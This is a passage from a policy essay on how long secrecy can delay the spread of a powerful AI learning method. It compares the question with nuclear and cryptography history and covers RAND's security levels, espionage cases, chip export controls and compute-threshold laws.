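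The physicists finished their design in about three years. Nobody built the device, but experienced weapons designers judged it on paper. After the last briefing, James Frank, one of those designers, told the team the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design could no longer stop a government with capable physicists, but weaker evidence about amateurs. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on. Frank also criticized the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He thought real understanding was much harder to transfer.

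The basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print longer. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's conjectures about it. A judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar content. MacKenzie notes that the lawsuit backfired by drawing attention to Morland's inferences and in effect confirming some of them. A student working for the magazine's side also found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

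American scientists had that idea in 1951, so secrecy kept it from the public for about 28 years. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb of this kind in 1955, Britain followed in 1957, and China and France had theirs by 1968. A short secret can stay hidden from the public for decades while well-funded rivals get it. If a dangerous learning algorithm followed this pattern, premise 2 would be true for states and large companies long before anyone else.

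### Tacit knowledge

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh make the strongest argument against treating the bomb as a compact secret. They argue that designing a weapon takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. If a generation of designers died without training successors, they say, that skill would be lost even though the written records would survive, and later builders would have to go through something like the original invention again. They claim that the world could in that sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

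The first builders of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for his laboratory at Los Alamos called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

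Knowing the design of the American atomic bomb did not make it quick to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, recalled that the stolen information hardly reduced the amount of experimental work. The British copy took five years, even though about twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British had planned for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people and ended up with more than 5,000.

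However, these delays had other causes too. Britain spent far less than the United States, and the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to produce plutonium in a country that the war had ruined. Bostrom, whose thought experiment about nuclear weapons comes up below, cites an estimate that without spies the Soviet bomb would have come a year or two later, so the documents may have saved more time than Khariton's remark suggests. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the skill is nearly impossible to rebuild. (North Korea's weak first test, in 2006, came after he wrote.)

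MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons for caution. Later builders know roughly how hard the task is, they can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, and the research does not rule out a quicker route to a crude device. So acquiring the tacit knowledge probably takes a newcomer years and a good deal of money, but the need for it has not stopped a determined state.

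### The barrier that held

The main obstacle to building a bomb has been obtaining fissile material. In the Nth Country Experiment, the design took three person-years. At $15,000 a year, a generous salary at the time, that work would have cost $45,000. According to the records, a typical plant for producing the plutonium would have cost $60 million, more than 1,000 times as much, plus $10 million a year to run. Such a plant is also much harder to hide than a three-person design team.

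In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. The scarcity of fissile material explains only part of the difference. Some countries that could have produced it, such as Sweden and Japan, chose not to build weapons, and treaties made that choice easier. But the material also gave inspectors something to check under those treaties.

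Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world without that barrier, where Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. (Physics does not allow this.) Szilard wants to stop other physicists from publishing anything that leads to the discovery, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Something like this happened in 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published a step toward plutonium because they had not seen its connection with weapons.

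Bostrom then supposes that the US government bans research in nuclear physics. Expelled students guess at the reason, and some guess correctly. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret, an employee reveals it by accident, or scientists abroad discover it themselves. Once people start destroying cities, governments try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, and impose surveillance on the same scale. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. He concludes about the real history that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

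This scenario is the nuclear counterpart of a learning algorithm that is short and needs little compute. It shows that secrecy could do little in the worst case, but it gives no reason to think the worst case is likely. Robin Hanson makes this objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He has seen no data showing that small groups are gaining the power to do ever more harm, and he warns against designing policy around extreme examples. His criticism of how people use the scenario is fair, but a single discovery of this kind could happen without such a trend.

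A powerful AI system might also be useful for defense, unlike the battery and piece of glass that Szilard has in Bostrom's story. If the first group to train such a system could control it, the group might be able to use it to find and repair weaknesses before others had one.

### A method found twice

Cryptography provides an example of a short secret that people could use without special material. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and large organizations put a lot of work into distributing keys. In 1969 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ began to suspect that a shared key was unnecessary. He proved that a system without one was possible in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build.

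Mathematicians at GCHQ looked for a practical version for three years without success. Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found one in November 1973, and his slides, Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, fit the method into one small diagram. The recipient picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. To send a message C, which is a number smaller than N, the sender calculates

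D = C^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient recovers the message with

C = D^d mod N

Here d is a number for which N × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the least common multiple of P − 1 and Q − 1. If P = 3 and Q = 11, then N = 33, the least common multiple of 2 and 10 is 10, and d = 7 works because 33 × 7 = 231. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2³³ mod 33, which is 8. The recipient recovers the message by calculating 8⁷ mod 33, which is 2. An eavesdropper can easily work out P and Q from 33, but if each prime has 300 digits, no published method can work them out from N in a practical amount of time.

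Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a different method in 1974. GCHQ kept both methods secret and used neither, partly because the computers of the 1970s were too slow. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method as Williamson in November 1976, and in April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described one very close to Cocks's. Secrecy had kept Williamson's method from the public for about two years and Cocks's for less than three and a half. GCHQ did not publicly claim the discoveries until December 1997.

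No leak seems to have been involved, and Diffie later accepted GCHQ's account of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of rediscovery. Both discoveries were probably prompted by the spread of computers by the 1970s and the growing need to send secure messages between them. The AI companies' separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 also had a common cause. The rediscoverers of GCHQ's method were a few academics with small budgets, so a short method can also reach people with much less money than its first discoverers if checking an idea takes only pencil and paper.

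Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour to find a method once they had heard Ellis's idea, according to *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Other GCHQ mathematicians had known the idea for three years without finding one. The right person may therefore solve a well-stated problem quickly, but that speed is little guide to how soon such a person will come along.

### Export controls and code as speech

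Once the methods were public, the US government tried to limit the spread of software that used them. It classified encryption programs as munitions, which nobody could export without a license. The government was reasonably concerned that strong encryption would make it harder to read the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for several years over possible violations of US export rules but brought no charges. Those rules covered disks and the internet but generally not printed paper, so volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP's printed code and rebuilt the program. The export versions of American web browsers used keys so short that in 1995 a French student found one in eight days.

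The controls therefore did little to keep strong encryption from anyone who made an effort to get it, although they probably delayed its use in ordinary commercial products, which was of some use to intelligence agencies. They also weakened security for millions of people who just used the software they were given.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. In 1992 he had asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method whose code filled fewer than four printed pages. Officials told him he needed a license, even for his academic paper, though they later changed their minds about the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules violated the constitutional right to free speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that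 people write and read, to express ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations.

The government argued that it was controlling only what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. The judges replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials power over speech. Their reply is stronger today, because a coding agent could turn a plain-English description of a program, like the one Bernstein wrote, into working software. A rule that restricted code but not prose would now be very easy to get around.

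The decision never became binding because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules for publicly available code before the rehearing. In 2003, a judge dismissed the rest of the case after officials said they would no longer enforce parts of the rules (McCullagh, 2003). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes this as a deliberate strategy of loosening rules whenever courts seemed likely to strike them down. Another appeals court did rule in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the Constitution protects source code, and that ruling stands.

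Neither case settles what would happen to a dangerous learning algorithm. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the nation. Such a claim might justify blocking publication. The court also expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that machines run and people don't normally read. A file of trained weights is more like object code than like Bernstein's four pages, so the law may protect publication of the short algorithm better than publication of the large model it produces.

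### Which history an AI method would follow

| Secret | What was short | What was scarce | How long secrecy held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per split, 1939 | one number | laboratories able to measure it | about five weeks |
| Carbon's suitability for reactors, 1940 | one number | an accurate measurement | the rest of the war, against Germany |
| Fission bomb | the principle, but not a working design | fissile material, engineering skill | four years against the Soviet Union, which had spies |
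| Hydrogen bomb | the basic idea | a working fission bomb to build on | about four years against the Soviet Union, 28 against the public |
| Public-key encryption | a few lines | at first, fast enough computers | two to three and a half years |
| Encryption software | under four pages, for Snuffle | almost nothing | controls slowed commercial use until 2000 but did not contain the methods |

Secrecy alone usually delayed capable rivals by a few years at most. How far a secret spread after that depended on what people needed to use it. If a dangerous learning algorithm costs $10,000 to train, as Byrnes's figures imply, it resembles PGP, and anyone who reads the method can use it. If it costs $170 million, it looks more like a plutonium plant, which would cost roughly $600 million in today's money, though more buyers could afford the AI system.

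The nuclear comparison is too reassuring in other ways. The amount of fissile material a bomb needs depends on physics and doesn't shrink much from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability may be falling tenfold annually. Someone who steals a model's weights can also make any number of copies, which a bomb thief can't do. Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier in software. Soviet engineers who had the American design still had to learn how to make every part, whereas a developer who obtains a rival's training code already has the working parts and can ask a coding agent to help fit them to different chips.

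The comparison with cryptography is also misleading. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread did far more good than harm. Nobody should expect the same of a system that could help its owner attack a power grid. Academics can also test an encryption method on paper, but they would have to pay for training runs to test a learning algorithm.

GCHQ also gained very little from its head start, because it filed the methods away without using them. An AI company would have strong commercial reasons to use a new learning algorithm at once. It could achieve a great deal in three years, but rivals would soon see from its products that there was something to find.

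## Keeping an algorithmic insight secret inside a company

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy institute, that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he was sure people were trying to steal these secrets and thought they might be succeeding. He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage at the time, so he had some reason to stress the danger.

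The $100 million figure is easy to believe. A trick that saves 10 percent of the compute is worth $100 million on a training run that costs $1 billion, but only $100,000 on a run that costs $1 million. Amodei's remark is useful testimony that valuable insights can be very short, but a $100 million secret may be a modest improvement to a known method and nothing like a new core learner.

Unlike GCHQ, a company that found a new core learner would want to use it while keeping it secret. The weights would be easier to guard than the method. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but the method is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

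### What makes an insight easy to lose

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND studied how to keep algorithmic insights secret by extending an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for opponents of different strengths, and how well defenses would work. Most specialized in security engineering, security leadership, hardware or human intelligence. Only one came from AI research, which weakens the study's conclusions about how much security would disrupt research.

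In the study, an insight's exposure depends on four properties. The first is size, since an employee can memorize a few lines of pseudocode but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. The third is medium, since stealing code, documents and memories takes different methods, and many insights exist in all three. The fourth is observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned before answering.

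How much a thief would gain also depends on the insight's transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or rivals find it themselves.

A short core learner would be hard to keep secret on nearly all of these counts. Many engineers would need it to run the training, it would work on any suitable hardware, and outsiders could probably tell from the company's products that something had changed. The only factor that is hard to guess is how long the insight would stay valuable.

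Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants thought an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding is a judgment rather than a count of actual insights, but attention and the group-relative rule both fit it, since each was very valuable and can be written in one line.

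A stolen insight also stays useful longer than stolen weights, because the thief can apply it to every later model. A thief who can't train models could sell the insight to someone who can.

The study sorts 44 kinds of attack into nine categories, including software break-ins, stolen credentials, physical access, compromised suppliers and human sources. Of these, 38 carried over from earlier work on model weights, and the other six matter mainly because people can communicate an insight in words or glimpse it on a screen. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. They also thought amateurs could exploit several of the weaknesses, because it takes little skill to take advantage of careless staff and badly configured systems.

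### Five levels of protection

The study describes five levels of security, each of which should stop most opponents of matching strength. A central tool is the compartment, a group of people allowed to know a particular secret.

| Level | Opponent | What the company adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
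| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices and messages, security training, exit procedures, informal need-to-know sharing | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments, labels on sensitive documents, monitoring for unusual staff behavior, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with a state's resources | Networks cut off from the outside, two-person access, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the company operates |
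| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with a leading state's resources | Government-style vetting, isolated sites, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment | Security takes priority over convenience and keeping systems running |

Each level includes the ones below it. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. But weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a company that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights too.

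The opponents' budgets are small compared with Amodei's figure. A $10 million operation to steal a $100 million secret would, on average, pay for itself if it had more than a 10 percent chance of success. A company with several such secrets should therefore expect opponents at level 4, at least if a hostile state cares about the money or the technology as much as Amodei believes.

At level 4, employees would have to report personal relationships, submit publications for review and take mandatory vacations, partly so that irregularities would surface while they were away. The company would stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Anthropic and OpenAI could run their own models inside the secure area, but a developer that relies on another company's agent would lose much of its ability to write software. At level 5, researchers might have to live on site, and the rules would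 allow no exceptions, even during a technical emergency. Some of these measures would need government help, and the buildings and vetting could take years.

The ban on joining more than one top compartment may be the hardest rule for AI researchers. DeepSeek's engineers had to make dozens of tricks work together, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to know all of them. The experts disagreed about whether security justifies such burdens. Both sides mostly accepted that security was needed and that the burdens were heavy, so their disagreement was about how valuable the secrets were.

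Dividing knowledge among employees also protects a system of many tricks better than it protects a short secret. A company can't usefully divide a core learner that fits in one sentence, so it can only limit how many people know it. That number matters a lot. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 99 percent with 500 people and 18 percent with 20.

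Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, but they note that the answer depends partly on the harm an insight could enable and how likely others are to discover it. They call the broader question of whether to spread or restrict general improvements highly contested.

### Recent thefts and lawsuits

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later alleged that he had also uploaded files to an online storage service and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated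 with the Saudi government* (2026). By early December he was free on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors wanted him back in custody because of his extensive contact with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

No court has tried the case, and the original complaint did not specify why he wanted the recordings. But if the charge is true, it shows how someone could collect a company's methods without accessing its weights. KQED reports that executives used the room, so conversations there may have been more about strategy than algorithms.

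In August 2026 a judge threw out former Google engineer Linwei Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld seven convictions for stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still took thousands of pages about data-center technology from one of the world's richest companies.

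The case also shows how slowly the law works. Prosecutors say the thefts began in 2022, and Ding was convicted in January 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Punishment may deter other thieves, but an AI method could be out of date by the time a court rules on its theft.

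Civil lawsuits have done little to stop know-how from moving between employers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight employees left to work there. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI revised its complaint, and in June she dismissed it again, this time without letting xAI amend it again. She held that asking new employees about past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal secrets (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

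A company has a better chance against a person who took files. In a separate suit, xAI alleges that one of its first engineers admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). But it is hard to prove that a rival used the stolen secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that tracing stolen code's effect on a finished model would take access to the rival's systems, which a company doesn't have until the court orders the rival to disclose evidence. The company also has to identify its secret precisely enough for the rival to respond. All of this would be harder if the secret were a sentence that somebody remembered.

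American trade-secret law can make leaks less likely, but it doesn't stop a rival from using the same method if the rival finds it through its own research.

### How much lead secrecy can buy

Suppose a company finds a new method and tells no outsiders. Each year there is a 30 percent chance that the method leaks to a capable rival and a 50 percent chance that a rival finds it independently. Suppose also that these chances stay constant, that they don't affect each other, and that the lead ends as soon as any capable rival knows the method. The chance that the secret survives a year is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The lead can end at any time during a year, so its expected length is

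1 / (−ln 0.7 − ln 0.5) = 1 / (0.357 + 0.693) ≈ 0.95 years

or about 11 months. The logarithms convert yearly chances into continuous rates, which add up. The table gives the same calculation for other chances.

| Chance per year that a rival finds it | 30% chance of a leak | 5% chance of a leak | No leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 months | 5.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 16 months | 17 months |
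| 10% | 2.2 years | 6.4 years | 9.5 years |

Perfect secrecy adds less than a month in the top row, six months in the middle row and more than seven years in the bottom row. Expensive security is therefore worth most for methods that outsiders are unlikely to discover on their own, but a company has no reliable way to tell which ones those are. It might guess from how many failed attempts it needed, but a rival may be trying a different approach.

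The top row roughly matches the two to seven months that capable rivals have needed after a public announcement. Selling a product built on the secret would move a company toward that row, and so can remarks by its executives. At the CFR event, Amodei credited OpenAI with the first reasoning models and added, "without being too specific", that extending them beyond mathematics and programming would not be terribly difficult. He gave no technical details, but about 500 people in the hall and online learned that a leading company thought this direction would work.

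These figures are possible even if no single rival has a high chance of success. If five rivals each have an independent 13 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent. The chances are unlikely to stay constant. If AI systems did the searching and the rate of discovery doubled every year, the 9.5 years in the bottom right corner would fall to about 2.4.

In other ways the calculation understates the lead. A rival that learns the method still needs months to train a model with it. The rival also has a strong reason to keep the method from everyone else, so it may reach the public much later, as the idea behind the hydrogen bomb did. For proliferation to many actors, this delay in reaching the public matters more than the training time.

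### Hiding methods from outside researchers

A company that hides its methods from rivals usually also hides them from independent safety researchers and regulators. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. American developers still publish a good deal about their safety work. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic had published all of its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

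Chinese developers have tended to do the reverse. DeepSeek has published its methods and weights, but leading Chinese laboratories do not routinely publish details of tests for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue ends its developers did not intend. This comparison comes from *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security, who was not a neutral source. Publishing test results but not methods lets outsiders learn how a model behaves without learning how to build one. But if a new learning algorithm produced strange behavior, outsiders who knew only the test results would have trouble working out the cause or predicting what the next model would do.

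Many insights also belong on both sides of that division. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. It makes a model both more useful and better aligned with what people want, and anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every model they trained afterward. Amodei and five coauthors published an early version in 2017. Under strict secrecy, it might have stayed inside one or two companies, leaving safety researchers elsewhere without it.

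Companies can answer part of this objection by giving a few outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

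The extra risk of a leak from evaluators seems acceptable in most cases. If six evaluators each had a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a secret, the expected lead of 11 months would fall by less than three weeks. The lead would fall much more, from 9.5 years to about 6, for a method that rivals were unlikely to find and that would otherwise never leak. A company might then be tempted to keep evaluators away from that method, even though it would be the one that most needed checking.

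These arrangements are also voluntary, and the companies agree to the scope in advance. An evaluator can test a model thoroughly without learning how the company trained it, and redactions could remove the details other researchers would need to check the conclusions. A government that relied on embedded evaluators would need the power to keep them there if a company withdrew its consent. Employees can also scrutinize a company, and the RAND study includes protection for whistleblowers starting at level 2, but the stricter levels make it harder for a worried employee to know enough to report anything.

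### Slower research and more concentrated power

Strong security also slows the company's own research, and the table gives a rough idea of how much slowing is worthwhile. With a 50 percent chance of rediscovery, eliminating leaks extends the lead from 11 months to 17. If security slowed research by a third, the company would get about as much done in those 17 months as it would have in the original 11, and the only benefit would be the longer delay for its rivals. With a 10 percent chance of rediscovery, research would have to slow by more than three quarters before the longer lead no longer made up for the slowdown.

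For someone who mainly wants to prevent proliferation, the longer wait is the benefit, and a slower leader is not a drawback as long as the followers are even slower. But a company decides how much security to use based on its own profits, so it may choose security level 2 for a method that the rest of the world would want it to guard at level 5.

Successful secrecy would also concentrate power. Amodei argued at CFR that whoever dominates AI will have military and economic dominance everywhere. If he is right, a company that kept a much better learner to itself for years could become more powerful than most governments, and few outsiders would understand why. Supporters of secrecy can reply that the lead would probably be short, or that one careful holder is safer than hundreds of careless ones. These replies conflict, because a lead too short to give anyone dangerous power is also too short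 to keep the method from spreading for long.

A short lead could still help if the company used it to prepare defenses and told the government what was coming, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Defenders can replace a weak encryption method once they know about it. It is much less clear how they would use a year's warning of a cheap core learner. Officials who knew the method might also use it themselves.

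## What control of computing hardware can and cannot do

A company whose secret method leaks can't undo the leak, and it may never learn who has the method. Chips are much easier to track, because customs officers can count them and a seller who ships one no longer has it. Governments that want to slow the spread of dangerous AI have therefore mostly tried to control who gets advanced chips and who uses them for very large training runs.

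Large runs are also hard to hide. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At the lower speed, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as 17,000 American homes.

Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict the world's supply. However, the same chip can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or choose advertisements, so an inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they are calculating.

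### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and introduced case-by-case review. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

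Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because the older rules covered shipments and not remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to close that gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a license to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

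According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers that are networked to work as one count together.

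A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could do almost 10²⁵ FLOP a year, about three times what training DeepSeek-V3 took. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than ten years, so the limit is a serious obstacle to copying today's largest models. But it would not hinder training the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects, which by his figures would take 760 H100s about 18 hours.

The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That rule would have required licenses for chips worldwide and for some model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that the cancellation also removes the export category for weights. This leaves a gap, since a foreign group that obtained the weights of a dangerous model would need far fewer chips than one that had to train its own model.

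Chips are also hard to track after a sale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips then went on to other countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A US Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips after export.

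The controls make chips scarcer. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", never money. Even so, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to satisfy the 2022 rules. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without keeping them far from the frontier, and may have pushed them to use chips more efficiently.

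Export controls are also aimed at countries. They do nothing about a small group in Ohio or Munich that wants to rent 700 H100s.

### Laws triggered by training compute

Other laws apply once a training run passes a certain size, wherever the developer bought its chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

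California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws forbids a large training run or requires a license for one. The thresholds mainly exempt small developers from the paperwork. Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But these laws rely on developers to report themselves, and a criminal group has no good reason to do that, unlike a company with customers and offices in Europe.

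### How better methods erode a threshold

A fixed threshold covers less and less as methods improve. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, a rate of 3× a year gives 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. A rate of 16× gives 10²⁶ / 16⁴, or about 1.5 × 10²¹. Estimates of the true rate differ widely, and these two are well inside the range. The table prices each run at what DeepSeek paid per operation for V3. (Renting H100s at $3 an hour would cost about a fifth more.)

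| | FLOP needed | Cost of the run | H100s needed | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | $170 million | 29,000 for 100 days | Large technology companies, motivated states |
| After 4 years at 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | 360 for 100 days | Thousands of companies, many universities, a rich individual |
| After 4 years at 10× | 10²² | $17,000 | 3 for 100 days | A small startup, a hobbyist with savings |
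| After 4 years at 16× | 1.5 × 10²¹ | $2,600 | 1 for 44 days | Almost anyone who can afford a good computer |

These costs exclude staff, data and failed runs, which would matter most in the second row. They also don't account for computation getting cheaper. If the amount of computation per dollar doubles every two years, as it did for AI chips between 2006 and 2021, the last three costs would be a quarter of those shown.

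The compute needed for the capability in this example would fall below California's threshold almost immediately. It would fall below the EU's after 2.1 years if it shrank 3× a year, or after ten months at 16×. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds. The European Commission can already amend the EU's, and it can designate individual models below it. At 3× a year this could work for a while, since a threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP would still exclude most university projects. At 16× the threshold would have to fall to about 40 times the compute of the $48 *nanochat* run. Regulators would then have to oversee a huge number of small projects, nearly all harmless, with no practical way to find those that didn't report themselves.

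If only the algorithm leaked, rivals could not use distillation, and the 3× row would probably be closer than the 16× row.

### Why the largest investors usually get there first

The same improvements also help whoever has the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what follows from this. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money spent on training compute, i:

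p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

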